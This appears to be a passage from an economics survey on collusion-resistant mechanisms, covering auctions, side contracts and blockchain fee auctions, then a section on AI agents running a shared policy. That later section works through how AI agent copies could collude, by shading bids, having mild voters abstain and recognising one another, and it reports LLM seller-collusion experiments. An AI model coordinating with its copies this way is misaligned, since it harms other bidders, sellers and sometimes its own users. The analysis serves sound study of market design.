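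The colluders might try to influence the count at another price. The seller will choose a lower price only if it has more buyers, and a larger count is harder to influence. The chance of success therefore shrinks quickly from one price to the next, and the chances across all prices add up to order t/m, where m is roughly the number of people who bid at least the highest price that matters. The seller can limit the risk by considering only prices with a minimum number of buyers.

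This auction earns at least a quarter of the revenue from the best single price. It can lose up to half by skipping prices between the powers of two, and up to half of what remains by rounding the counts. Smaller ratios between the rounding points would lose less revenue but make collusion easier.

Even with this guarantee, a coalition can sometimes gain on average by lying. Suppose a person who values the product at 3 claims a value of 4, hoping to lower the price from 8 to 4 for her friends. If the price stays at 8, she loses nothing. If it falls to 4, she loses 1 and each friend who would have paid 8 gains 4, so a coalition might try this even though it rarely works.

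Goldberg and Hartline also design an auction for k units. The auction sets a price using a small random sample of bidders and, if too many people would accept that price, offers it only to a random subset. The risk of profitable collusion is of order t/k, and the auction achieves at least 1/32 of the maximum total value on average. This fraction is small, but unlike the fraction with posted prices, it doesn't fall as the number of bidders grows.

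### Bribes between people who hide information

So far, coalition members have known each other's values. Now suppose the second person in the queue knows only that the first person's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The second person offers the first a bribe b to decline the unit, and the first accepts if her value is at most 5 + b. She therefore also takes the bribe if her value is below 5, when she would have declined without it.

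| Bribe | Chance that the first person declines | Gain to the second person if she does | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 60% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 80% | 2 | 1.6 |

The second person does best by offering no bribe, although a deal would often benefit both. But private information does not always prevent bribery. *Bribing and signaling in second price auctions* studies two bidders who do not know each other's values, one of whom may offer the other a fixed bribe to stay out. There is an equilibrium with bribery and one without, but a plausible restriction on how bidders interpret unexpected offers rules out the equilibrium without bribery.

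Schummer describes related 1996 work by Jacques Crémer on efficient decisions with two outcomes. Some Groves mechanisms resist manipulation by pairs whose members need a strategy-proof way to share information with each other. Groups of three can manipulate all of these mechanisms, but two of the members can then manipulate the group's own plan.

### The side-contract model

Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, made collusion under private information part of the design problem. In the standard model, the designer and the participants act in this order:

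1. Each participant learns her own value or cost. The others know only how likely each possibility is.
2. The designer proposes a mechanism, and each participant decides whether to join.
3. A third party, who knows no more than the designer, proposes a side contract. It specifies what the members will report to the mechanism and pay one another, depending on what they tell the third party. The side payments must add up to zero.
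4. Each member accepts or refuses the contract. If anybody refuses, they all play the mechanism independently.
5. If everyone accepts, the members report their information to the third party, and the contract determines their reports to the mechanism and their side payments.

The third party represents whatever process the colluders use to reach an agreement. The contract must give members a reason to tell the third party the truth, and each member must expect to do at least as well by accepting the contract as by refusing it. The designer can use these constraints to limit collusion.

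In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, Che and Kim (2006) give an example in which a buyer needs a good from one of two suppliers. The suppliers' costs are independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, the lower bidder supplies the good and receives the higher bid, so the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, the one with the higher cost bids 1, and the buyer always pays 1.

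The buyer can instead pay a fixed 2/3 to the higher bidder, who must then pay the other supplier the lower bid to supply the good. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost θ bids 1/2 + θ/3. The cheaper supplier still supplies the good, and each supplier expects the same profit as in the second-price auction without collusion. Together they cannot get more money from the buyer or reduce the cost of supply, so they have nothing to gain by colluding.

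Che and Kim show that this idea works very generally. If participants are risk-neutral and have independent private information, the designer can achieve any expected payoff she could achieve without collusion. She arranges the payments so that her payoff is constant, which leaves the coalition with all the remaining gains and losses.

This works even when the designer wants an inefficient outcome, as when a seller keeps an item unless someone values it highly. The members would prefer an efficient outcome, but they would have to reward one another for revealing their information honestly. Without collusion, the designer must pay such rewards too, and she chooses the outcome that leaves her the most after paying them. Any other outcome would leave less, so the members could not afford both the rewards and the designer's fixed payoff.

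The result has several limits:

- **Risk.** The participants bear all the risk. If the suppliers' costs are 0.9 and 0.95, they bid 0.8 and about 0.82. The first loses 0.1 and the second about 0.13. Suppliers who dislike risk or have little cash would want compensation for this.
- **Related information.** If the participants' private information is correlated, the method generally works with three or more participants but not with two.
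- **Partial coalitions.** If only some participants collude, the designer has to identify two who would belong to any coalition. The others must be willing to join and be honest whatever anyone else reports.
- **Beliefs.** Refusing a side contract must not lead the others to expect something unreasonable about the person who refused.

*Modeling collusion as an informed principal problem* finds that the designer can also prevent collusion at no cost when one of the colluders, rather than a neutral third party, proposes the contract, provided that the colluders have already decided whether to join the mechanism.

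### Colluding before deciding to join

If the two suppliers could compare costs before joining, they would stay away whenever both costs were above 2/3, avoiding a loss but leaving the buyer with nothing. Pavlov (2008), in *Auction design in the presence of collusion*, shows how much this timing matters by comparing three ways to sell an item to two bidders. The bidders' values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

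The first is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 1/2. In the second, each bidder pays an entry fee of 5/24 and all later payments are between the bidders. In the third, the seller receives 5/9 if she sells the item and nothing otherwise. If only one person bids, that bidder pays the 5/9. If both bid, the higher bidder gets the item and pays her bid to the other bidder, who pays the 5/9 to the seller.

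| Method | Revenue without collusion | Collusion after joining | Collusion before joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, minimum 1/2 | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Entry fees | 0.417 | 0.417 | About 0.344 |
| Fixed price of 5/9 on each sale | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.417 |

In the second-price auction, colluders buy the item for 1/2 whenever one of them values it at more than 1/2. With entry fees, they don't enter if both values are below the total fee of 5/12.

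With the third method, honest bidders buy the item whenever the higher value is above 1/2, even though the price is 5/9. Colluders could save money by buying only when the higher value is above 5/9, but bidders with high values would refuse this agreement. If the two bidders share the savings equally, a bidder who values the item at 1 expects a profit of only about 0.360 from the agreement, compared with 0.375 from the auction. They cannot give more of the savings to bidders with high values, because others would then exaggerate their values.

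Pavlov proves that a seller can avoid all losses from collusion in a class of such settings, but not in all of them. He analyzes the sale of one item to a cartel of all the bidders, whose values have the same distribution. The later timing in Che and Kim's model may fit employees who first meet after signing their contracts. Pavlov's earlier timing seems more realistic for an established cartel, which can talk before any auction.

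*Incentive-Compatible Collusion-Resistance via Posted Prices* (2024) considers only deals that are voluntary and give their members a reason to be honest. It finds that, for a single bidder, the deterministic, strategy-proof auctions that resist such deals are again posted prices. For well-behaved value distributions, any price up to the one a monopolist would choose resists these deals, as long as it is at least as large as any fixed amount that the auction destroys.

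### Asking coalitions to report themselves

Green and Laffont note that a designer who knows which coalitions exist can treat each one as a single participant. In 2012, Jing Chen and Silvio Micali proposed an auction in which each bidder reports her value and whom she is colluding with, and the auction gives her an incentive to report both truthfully.

In the auction with values of 10, 8 and 3, the seller could treat the first two bidders as one if they say they are colluding. The 10-bidder then wins and pays 3, the highest bid from outside the coalition. The two could get the same price by colluding in secret, so they have no reason to hide their agreement. The impossibility theorem for efficient mechanisms does not apply, because bidders report whether they are colluding as well as their values. But the seller should ignore a claim of collusion unless both bidders make it, or the 10-bidder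 could lower the price by naming an honest rival as her accomplice.

This approach ensures that the item goes to the person who values it most, but the seller still gets 3 instead of 8. It may therefore suit a government that wants a licence put to good use better than it suits a seller who wants to make money. Where collusion is illegal, bidders would need to trust that their reports will not lead to prosecution.

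## Can a blockchain fee auction withstand collusion with the party that runs it?

So far, the operator of a mechanism has followed its rules, and only the participants could collude. On a blockchain, the party that runs the auction can join the coalition too.

A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together, adding transactions in batches called blocks. Each block has limited space, so users bid for a place in it. A block producer, whom most of this literature calls the miner, chooses which bids go into the block. Fixed rules in the blockchain's software then determine which of these transactions are confirmed, what each user pays and how much the miner receives. The rules can also "burn" some of what users pay, which takes that money out of circulation. This procedure is called a transaction fee mechanism.

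Chung and Shi (2021), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, explain why collusion is a serious concern in blockchain fee auctions. The miner can't change the software, but she can leave out bids, add fake ones, and make binding deals with users through smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that carry out agreed payments automatically. Most research looks at deals between miners and users rather than among users, because users come and go while large miners are easy to find.

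Suppose a block holds two bids, and the software runs a second-price auction between them and pays the proceeds to the miner. With bids of 10, 8 and 3, the miner should earn 8. But she can replace the bid of 8 with a fake bid of 9.9 and earn 9.9. The fake bid costs her nothing because the software does not confirm it. She could also pay the bidder who offered 8 to bid 9.9.

### What the mechanism should achieve

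Researchers usually want a fee mechanism to have three properties:

- **User honesty.** The mechanism is strategy-proof for users, provided that the miner follows the rules.
- **Miner honesty.** Whatever the users bid, the miner cannot earn more by leaving out bids or adding fake ones.
- **Collusion resistance.** The miner and users cannot gain by deviating together.

The last property has three rival definitions. A mechanism is c-side-contract-proof (c-SCP) if no coalition of the miner and at most c users can raise its total payoff by deviating, whatever the other users bid. Global SCP requires this only of the coalition of the miner and all users. That coalition has no outsiders to exploit, so it can gain only by burning less money or by giving places in the block to users who value them more.

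Tim Roughgarden had earlier proposed OCA-proofness, where OCA stands for "off-chain agreement". It also considers the coalition of everyone, but requires only that some bidding rule, honest or not, maximises the total payoff. The rule can be something like "bid half your value", but each user's bid must depend only on her own value and never exceed it.

*Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung, Roughgarden and Shi, 2024) separates these definitions with an auction that gives places to the highest bidders and charges nothing. Suppose there is one place, and two users value it at 10 and 8. If both bid honestly, the first user gets it, and no other outcome has a higher total payoff. The auction therefore satisfies global SCP and OCA-proofness. But it is not even 1-SCP, because the miner earns nothing by following the rules and can gain by selling the place privately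 to the second user.

Conversely, a mechanism can resist a small coalition but fail against larger ones. In another of their auctions, there is room for everyone and the software burns all fees, but it halves the fee if more than ten users pay. Suppose the fee falls from 8 to 4, and exactly ten users each value a place at 9. If the miner adds a fake bid, she pays 4 for it and each user saves 4. The miner and one user together gain nothing, but a coalition of the miner and two users gains 4, and one with all ten users gains 36. This auction is 1-SCP but not 2-SCP, and it fails global SCP and OCA-proofness.

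### Ethereum's fee mechanism

Bitcoin uses a first-price auction, in which the highest bidders win and pay their own bids. Ethereum uses EIP-1559, in which the software sets a base fee before the bids arrive, adjusts it according to recent demand and burns it. Users can add a tip for the miner.

Suppose the base fee is 5, and three users value a place in the block at 10, 8 and 3. If there is room for everyone willing to pay the base fee, no one needs to tip, and the first two users get in for 5 each. The base fee then works like a posted price that no user can influence. The miner earns nothing whatever she does, and she can't profit from a deal with the third user because the two of them would have to burn 5 to get a place worth 3.

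The auction must burn the base fee to prevent collusion between the miner and users. If the miner received the base fee, she could refund 4 of it to the third user. The user would then pay 1 for a place worth 3 and the miner would earn 1, so both would be better off.

Roughgarden showed that EIP-1559 has all three properties when the base fee is high enough for everyone willing to pay it to fit into the block. When the base fee is too low, users compete through tips, and the mechanism becomes a first-price auction. If there is only one place, the user who values it at 10 should offer just enough to beat her rival, so bidding her true value is no longer best. We could abolish tips, but then the miner could sell places privately.

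| Mechanism, when demand exceeds space | User honesty | Miner honesty | Resists miner and one user | Resists miner and all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction without burning | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| EIP-1559 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EIP-1559 without tips | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Chung and colleagues counted 5,840 full blocks among the 256,595 that Ethereum produced between 1 January and 5 February 2024, or about 2.3%. This figure is old, and demand and block capacity can change. It may also understate the problem, because blocks tend to fill up during major events such as sudden price movements, when a place in one is probably worth more.

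### Why no mechanism has all the properties

Chung and Shi prove that if block space is limited, the only mechanism that satisfies both user honesty and 1-SCP is one that never confirms a transaction. The first part of the proof shows that the miner's revenue must always be zero under any mechanism with both properties, even when space is unlimited.

Suppose the mechanism does not randomise and every bid except Ann's is fixed. User honesty then implies that Ann starts to win a place at some threshold, say 5, and pays exactly 5 whenever she wins.

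1. If Ann changes her bid without crossing 5, her payoff stays the same. The miner's revenue must stay the same too, because otherwise the miner could pay her to submit whichever bid earns more.
2. Suppose the miner's revenue rises by 1 when Ann's bid crosses 5. If Ann's true value is 4.9, she loses only 0.1 by bidding 5, so the miner can pay her to do it. If revenue falls at the threshold instead, the miner can pay a user whose value is 5.1 to bid less than 5. Revenue therefore cannot change at the threshold either.
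3. It follows that no single user's bid affects the miner's revenue. We can lower all the bids to zero one at a time without changing it. At the end nobody pays anything, so revenue is zero, and it must have been zero from the start.

For mechanisms that randomise, the proof treats Ann and the miner as one bidder whose payment is Ann's payment minus the miner's revenue. Roger Myerson showed that when honest bidding is best for a bidder, her chance of winning at each bid determines how her expected payment varies with her bid. Honest bidding must be best both for Ann and for the combined bidder, and they have the same chance of winning at each bid. Their expected payments can therefore differ only by a constant. That difference is the miner's expected revenue, so Ann's bid again has no effect on it.

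The second part of the argument relies on limited block space. Suppose a block has room for 100 transactions and, given some list of bids, the mechanism confirms a bid of 7. Now add 101 users who each value a place at 8. At least one of them, Beth, is left out. The miner can ask Beth to bid 7, substitute her bid for the original bid of 7 and ignore the other new users. The mechanism receives the same bids as before, so it confirms Beth's transaction. She pays at most 7 and gains at least 1, while the miner loses nothing because the miner's revenue is always zero. A mechanism can prevent such deals only by never confirming any transaction.

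### Coalitions of everyone

This proof relies on a miner and a user taking a place from someone else, which a coalition of everyone cannot do. Two papers from 2024 show that mechanisms satisfying only global SCP or OCA-proofness are still not much easier to find.

Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, study blocks that hold one transaction. A deterministic OCA-proof mechanism must include the highest bidder's transaction whenever her bid exceeds some fixed amount, and burn exactly that amount. User honesty then requires her to pay the lowest bid that would still have won, which is the second-highest bid if that exceeds the fixed amount. But the miner can raise this price by adding a fake bid just below the highest one, and keep the increase because the burn is fixed. So no non-trivial deterministic mechanism combines user honesty, miner honesty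 and OCA-proofness.

Chung and colleagues extend this result to blocks of any limited size and to randomised mechanisms, provided the mechanism asks users to bid their true values. Unlike the result on 1-SCP, theirs depends on the miner-honesty requirement, because the second-price auction in the table has the other two properties.

Their proof lets the coalition choose its bids after seeing the miner's random draws, so a suitable randomised mechanism might exist if the coalition has to bid first. Gafni and Yaish limit how well such a mechanism could perform for a block with one place. They divide the total payoff of the users and the miner by the value of always giving the place to the user who wants it most and burning nothing. Under any mechanism with user honesty, miner honesty and OCA-proofness, this ratio is at most 0.842 for some user values. It might be higher for other values, and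 even the best mechanism's worst case might be well below 0.842. Among mechanisms where multiplying all bids by the same number never changes who wins, only the trivial one has all three properties.

Assuming that values have an upper limit, which neither 2024 paper does, may also help. Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2025), in *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, report randomised mechanisms that give users and miners no incentive to be dishonest, resist collusion among all of them, and pay the miner. If values are bounded, these mechanisms work even when block space is limited.

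### Why two users are enough

*A Small Collusion is All You Need* (Gafni, 2025) shows that, under an assumption about ties, every mechanism that is 2-SCP is also c-SCP for any larger c. A designer who assumes that large coalitions are too difficult to organise, especially since Ethereum produces a block about every 12 seconds, would therefore not have many more mechanisms to choose from.

The proof starts with a profitable deal between the miner and a large group, and breaks it into steps in which one user at a time changes her bid. Users who raise their bids and get a place go first, then those who lower their bids, then those who raise their bids but don't get a place. With this order, at least one step must be profitable for the group.

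In that step, only one user changes her bid, and the others benefit. But she may lose 10 while three others gain 4 each, so no single beneficiary could compensate her. The proof avoids this problem by changing her true value. If the mechanism is 2-SCP, the group's gain must come at the exact bid where she starts or stops winning a place. If her value is very close to that bid, crossing it costs her and the miner almost nothing, while the others still gain. The miner, this user and one of the beneficiaries can then profit on their own.

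Gafni concludes that a miner needs only two partners to exploit any vulnerable mechanism, but this holds only for some of the values that users might have. A miner who faces the original group might still have to recruit all four users. Designers can therefore use the theorem to identify which mechanisms are completely safe, but it is less helpful for judging how often a small coalition could succeed against the others.

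The assumption about ties concerns users who gain nothing because they lose or pay their full bids. If someone without a place changes her bid and still doesn't get one, none of these users may gain or lose a place. Ordinary auctions satisfy this assumption, and Gafni leaves open whether the theorem holds without it. The theorem does not extend to coalitions with one user, since the auction that halves its fee is 1-SCP but not 2-SCP.

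Gafni uses the theorem to identify the mechanisms that resist collusion. If a block has room for only one transaction, the 1-SCP mechanisms are exactly the first-price auctions with a burned minimum price, which is essentially how EIP-1559 works. If there is room for every transaction, posted prices with all fees burned are the only 2-SCP mechanisms in which users bid honestly.

A designer who gives up user honesty can therefore keep collusion resistance. Gafni suggests that this might be acceptable because many users already rely on software to estimate what they should bid. But the definition of collusion resistance compares collusion with everybody bidding their full value. In a first-price auction, such bidding leaves every user with a payoff of zero and gives the miner everything not burned. Users would not bid like that, so it is unclear how much the guarantee means in practice.

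### Making fake bids expensive

These impossibility results assume that a fake bid costs nothing unless the software confirms it in the current block. On Bitcoin, however, nobody can withdraw a transaction after sending it to the network, so a later miner may include the fake bid and collect the fee.

Chung and Shi design a "burning second-price auction" that uses this. Suppose a block holds four bids, and the software confirms the top two and charges each the third-highest bid. The miner receives the sum of the third and fourth bids, and the software burns the rest of the payments. With bids of 10, 8, 3 and 2, the two winners pay 3 each, the miner gets 5 and the software burns 1.

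If the miner replaces the lowest bid with a fake bid of 7, her revenue rises from 5 to 10, but she may later have to pay 7 for the fake transaction. If she instead persuades the 3-bidder to bid 7, her revenue rises by 4, but that user may later pay 7 for a transaction worth 3 to her, a loss of 4 that would cancel the gain. When colluders expect to pay such bids in full, the auction satisfies user honesty, miner honesty and 1-SCP.

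To resist collusion involving c users, the auction confirms only about one in c of the top bids, chosen at random. If colluders expect to pay only a fraction of their excess bids, the auction has to reduce the number of confirmed transactions by the same fraction. Protection against ten colluding users would waste most of the block even in the best case. The auction also works less well on blockchains like Ethereum, where a transaction may be able to expire after a particular block.

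### Honest users and committees

The designer could also assume that some users will always be honest. Suppose there is room for everyone, and she can count on at least 100 honest users to pay a fee of 1. The software can then pay the miner a fixed 100 and burn the rest. No coalition can change this amount, so the proof of zero revenue no longer applies. In 2023, Wu, Shi and Chung studied mechanisms that rely on honest users. Gafni and Yaish report that the three found strict limits on the miner's revenue, even with cryptography, weaker definitions of honesty and unlimited space, and designed mechanisms that reach these limits. In practice, the software cannot count the honest users because anyone can create fake ones.

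A committee of miners could replace the single miner and run the auction jointly through multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that would prevent any member from leaving out bids or changing the result. This blocks the second part of Chung and Shi's proof, in which the miner ignores some of the bids. The first part still applies because it uses only false bids, so a committee does not solve the revenue problem.

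Chung and colleagues recount that Shi, Chung and Wu found a committee mechanism that satisfies user honesty, miner honesty and 1-SCP when block space is limited. Shi, Chung and Wu also proved that no such mechanism can be 2-SCP. A lottery among everyone willing to pay a burned fee shows why adding a second user to the coalition matters. Fake bids from a user or the committee members can't improve her chances, because they would compete with her own bid. But she can pay someone with a lower value to stay out, as in the earlier lottery for a single unit.

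### Threats instead of deals

A miner can also profit at users' expense without offering them a deal. Ganesh and colleagues describe a miner who threatens to exclude everyone who does not pay her a private entry fee of $5. Under EIP-1559, when the block has room for everyone, she earns nothing by following the rules, so she profits if even one user pays. Collusion resistance does not rule this out, because it only prevents deals that raise the coalition's total payoff, and the fee just moves money from users to the miner.

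In 2024, the same three researchers proposed that mechanisms should be off-chain influence-proof, meaning that a miner who knows the distribution of users' values cannot raise her expected revenue through any private scheme. They proved that no mechanism can combine this property with user honesty, miner honesty and collusion resistance, even if it uses cryptography.

A posted price shows the conflict. Suppose there is room for everyone, and users' values are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. A monopolist would charge 5, so if the mechanism charges 5 and gives the miner all the revenue, she has no reason to threaten anyone. But she can gain by admitting a user with a value of 3 and secretly refunding most of the fee. Burning the fee prevents the refund but makes threats profitable again.

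Ganesh and colleagues (2025) show that without cryptography or randomisation, the only mechanisms that resist threats and keep users and miners honest are posted prices with a carefully chosen burn. These need enough block space for everyone and information about the distribution of users' values. When space is limited, a second-price auction with encrypted bids also works. The miner must choose which bids to include, add any fake ones and set a minimum price before she can read the bids.

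Resistance to deals seems more important when miners and users trust each other, as when one company runs an exchange and also produces blocks, while resistance to threats matters more for users who deal with strangers. Even if the auction doesn't resist threats, a user who can wait has some protection, because a different miner may produce the next block.

### Protecting the people who stay honest

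In *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*, Zhang, Park and Wu (2026) instead require a mechanism to be rational-harm-proof, meaning that nobody can hurt an honest participant without also hurting herself. The second-price auction fails this test because it is bossy. Unlike nonbossiness, the requirement also covers miners and their coalitions with users. Such a coalition may still profit by deviating, but not at the expense of honest participants.

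Zhang and colleagues consider four properties for blocks with limited space and a single miner: user honesty, miner honesty, positive revenue for the miner, and rational-harm proofness against the miner and one user. A mechanism can have any three but not all four. The first-price auction, for example, lacks only user honesty. It is rational-harm-proof because users who bid their full values have no profit to lose.

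If we give up the miner's revenue instead, the mechanism cannot confirm any transactions when there are more bids than places, which is when users need an auction. Because the miner earns nothing, she also loses nothing by leaving out honest users. If we also require that she cannot harm them by acting alone, only the trivial mechanism remains.

Zhang and colleagues get a better result with a randomised committee mechanism, which has user honesty, miner honesty and positive revenue, and is rational-harm-proof against users, miners and coalitions of both. These guarantees hold as long as fewer than half of the committee members are dishonest. The mechanism has to be randomised, because any deterministic committee mechanism with user honesty and protection against harm by users must confirm no transactions when there are more users than places in the block. The committee also has to run its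 cryptography quickly enough for every block, which may be difficult on a busy blockchain.

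## Which guarantees hold when many participants run the same AI policy?

Copies of one AI system may not need to find partners and agree on a deal, as colluding miners do. Suppose thousands of people let the same AI agent bid for them in auctions. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its information, such as its user's value for an item, into a bid. If the developer changes this rule, all the copies change how they bid at once, without exchanging messages.

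A common-policy deviation changes, for several participants at once, the rule by which each computes its report from its own information. Strategy-proofness does not cover such a change, because the standard definition in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* varies one participant's report and holds the others fixed. The deviation benefits the copies if it raises their total payoff, averaged over all the preferences their users might have. Each copy knows only its own user's preferences, so the copies can't plan as precisely as a fully informed coalition. But they don't need to persuade each other, and no copy can back out. The worked examples of these deviations below are original calculations, not published results.

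### Whose interests do the copies serve?

Copies of the same AI policy may serve different users, as when many people use the same shopping assistant. A shared rule can benefit every user on average but leave one of them worse off in a particular auction or vote. That user might reasonably feel let down.

If all the copies serve one owner, only her total profit matters. She can pool their information and move money between them, so the designer in effect faces a single participant who occupies several positions in the mechanism, and the right standard is protection against side payments.

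An owner who can add copies at will can also use false-name bidding. Suppose a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction sells two items. A rival values the pair at 10, the owner values the pair at 8, and neither has any use for a single item. If the owner bids honestly, the rival wins. But she can enter as two bidders, each claiming to value a different item at 11. Either claim alone would beat the rival, so neither false bidder is pivotal and neither pays anything. The owner gets both items free, although the rival values them more. The two supporters of the public project used the same trick, but here one person can do it alone.

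Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara proved in 2004 that no auction for combinations of items can be both efficient and safe from bidders who use false names. Software makes the problem worse. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) notes that developers can fork or restart an agent at almost no cost, so a banned agent may soon return with a slightly different identity.

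### Two copies in a second-price auction

Suppose two copies bid for different users in a second-price auction, and each user's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The higher value is 2/3 on average and the lower is 1/3. If both copies bid honestly, the winner gains 1/3 on average. Each copy wins half the time, so each earns 1/6 on average.

Now suppose both copies bid 1% of their users' values. The user with the higher value still wins, but she pays only 1% of the lower value. If both bid a fraction b of value, each earns 1/3 − b/6 on average, which is about 0.332 when b is 1%. A smaller fraction is always better as long as it is above zero. At zero the bids tie, so the winner is random regardless of value, and each copy earns only 1/4 on average.

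| What the copies do | Average profit of first copy | Average profit of second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Both bid honestly | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| A public coin decides who bids 1 and who bids 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Both bid 1% of value | 0.332 | 0.332 |
| First bids honestly, second bids 1% of value | 0.495 | 0.003 |

Independent bidders could use the coin, because neither can gain by breaking that agreement. They could not rely on the 1% rule, because a bidder who returned to honest bidding while the other kept shading would raise her average profit from 0.332 to 0.495. That deal is not self-enforcing, so coalition-proofness does not count it as a threat. But this reasoning assumes that a member can leave the deal. If the developer sets the rule and users cannot override it, neither copy can return to honest bidding alone, and coalition-proofness offers no protection.

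Some common remedies for collusion depend on one member acting against the rest, which copies that follow one fixed rule may never do. Idowu and colleagues recount the case for sealed bids, which let a cartel member undercut the others without immediate detection. They also describe leniency programmes, which start a race to confess by rewarding the first member to report the cartel.

A developer does not have to intend any of this. Suppose each copy bids a fraction b of its value, b is currently one half, and training adjusts b to raise profit. If training changes one copy's fraction while holding the other's fixed, that copy's profit rises with b at a rate of 1/3, so training pushes its bids up towards its true values. If training changes both fractions together and rewards the copies' average profit, that average falls as b rises, at a rate of 1/6, so training pushes bids down.

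### Why averaging over roles works like a side payment

In the auction, the copy with the lower value loses nothing by shading its bid, but common-policy deviations can also work when somebody loses. Suppose three copies vote for their users on two options, and a coin toss settles ties. Each user is equally likely to favour either option, and equally likely to be mild or strong. A mild user gains 1 if her option wins and loses 1 otherwise, while a strong user gains or loses 10. All draws are independent.

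In a vote between two options, majority rule is strongly group strategy-proof, because everyone who wants to change the result is already voting for the other option. But participants running the same AI policy can raise their expected total payoff by adopting a rule that those with weak preferences abstain.

| Number of strong users | Probability | Expected total if all vote | Expected total if mild users abstain |
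|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 15 | 15 |
| Average | | 8.25 | 9.375 |

The gain is 1.125 in total, or 0.375 per copy, and comes entirely from cases with one strong user. If both mild users oppose her, voting gives the three a total of 1 + 1 − 10 = −8, while abstaining gives 10 − 1 − 1 = 8. Each mild user loses 2, and the strong user gains 20.

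Normally the strong user would have to pay the other two for this favour. Here each user is equally likely to be the strong one, so each expects an equal share of any increase in the total. The chance of receiving the favour later takes the place of a payment. Group strategy-proofness does not help because it rules out lies that benefit the members at a particular list of preferences, whereas the copies' rule only has to benefit them on average.

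The argument depends on users' roles changing from one election to the next. A user who knows that she is mild expects a payoff of 0.5 if everyone votes and zero under the abstention rule. If she is mild in every election, she gives up influence each time and gets nothing back, so her agent would serve her better by voting.

In larger elections, the square-root threshold is no guide to what such copies can do, because it assumes independent votes.

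### Posted prices and a queue

A posted price with unlimited supply withstands common-policy deviations for the same reason it withstands bribes. One copy's decision doesn't affect what the others can get, so no shared rule can beat honest buying on average.

This protection disappears if there is only one unit. Suppose the price is 5, two copies stand in a queue, and their users' values are independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. If the first copy declines, the second can buy at 5, which is worth 1.25 to its user on average. The copies therefore do better if the first buys only when its user's value is above 6.25, rather than above 5. This raises the users' expected total gain from 1.875 to about 1.953.

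In the earlier queue with private values, a bribe was too likely to go to someone who would have declined anyway. Linked copies don't have this problem because they don't have to pay each other to follow the rule.

| Mechanism | Linked copies with different users | One owner who adds copies |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction for one item | Vulnerable | Safe, since extra bids can only raise her price |
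| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction for several items | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Majority vote | Vulnerable | Vulnerable, since each copy adds a vote |
| Posted price, unlimited supply | Safe | Safe |

### Agents that recognise one another

A user who can replace her agent has a reason to do so in the auction, because an honest bidder does very well against a copy that shades its bid. The copies can remove this incentive if they can inspect each other. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such program cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other. If both players submit it, both cooperate and neither can gain by switching to a different program, so the pair is called a program equilibrium.

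The bidding agents could likewise bid 1% of value against an exact copy and bid honestly against everyone else. A user who switched to an honest bidder would then earn 1/6 instead of 0.332, so she would choose to keep the shared agent.

Exact matching is fragile, because a trivial difference between two programs would end the cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld and others (2023) proved that showing agents only a number that measures how similar they are can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to each other's code. A rough signal, such as the name of the rival's developer, might therefore be enough for bidding agents, though the theorem does not guarantee that any particular signal will work.

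In the simplest form of John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, each person asks which action she would like everybody to take, and then takes it. Honest bidding is not a Kantian equilibrium when two bidders choose what fraction of their value to bid, because each would like both to bid less. An AI agent might reason this way if it expects its copies to reach the same conclusion. A rule that the developer imposes on every copy requires neither this reasoning nor the transparency that program equilibrium requires.

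### Experiments with same-model and mixed-model sellers

Most of the relevant experiments use large language models (LLMs) as sellers that set prices repeatedly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that such sellers quickly reach prices above the competitive level on their own, partly to avoid price wars. Unrelated sellers in a repeated game can also keep prices high, because each expects the others to respond to a price cut with their own. High prices among copies are therefore weak evidence of a common-policy deviation, unless groups running different policies behave differently.

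In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues ran markets with five buyers and five sellers for 30 rounds. Sellers valued each lot of metal at $80 and buyers at $100, which makes $90 the competitive price. The sellers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or a mixture of the two.

| Sellers | Average trade price (95% interval) | Total profit (95% interval) |
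|---|---|---|
| Five GPT-4.1 | $91.44 (89.57–93.22) | $603 (474–746) |
| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude | $89.37 (87.82–90.97) | $638 (452–812) |
| Five Claude | $88.63 (86.33–90.97) | $536 (463–613) |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that mixed groups are not always less prone to collude. The mixed group had the highest profit, but its average price was slightly below the competitive level, and the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could be due to chance. The standard version of this market lets sellers message each other every round. In a separate comparison without messages, sellers did not keep their asking prices above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. The experiment is therefore better evidence about open communication than about silent coordination between copies.

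*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) reports that differences between sellers weaken collusion. The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, with ten runs of up to 1,000 periods for each pairing. Two patient sellers, told to value future profits, settled on prices 22% above the competitive level.

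| Change from two patient 32B sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| One seller cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| One seller cannot see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One seller uses a smaller 14B model | 21% |
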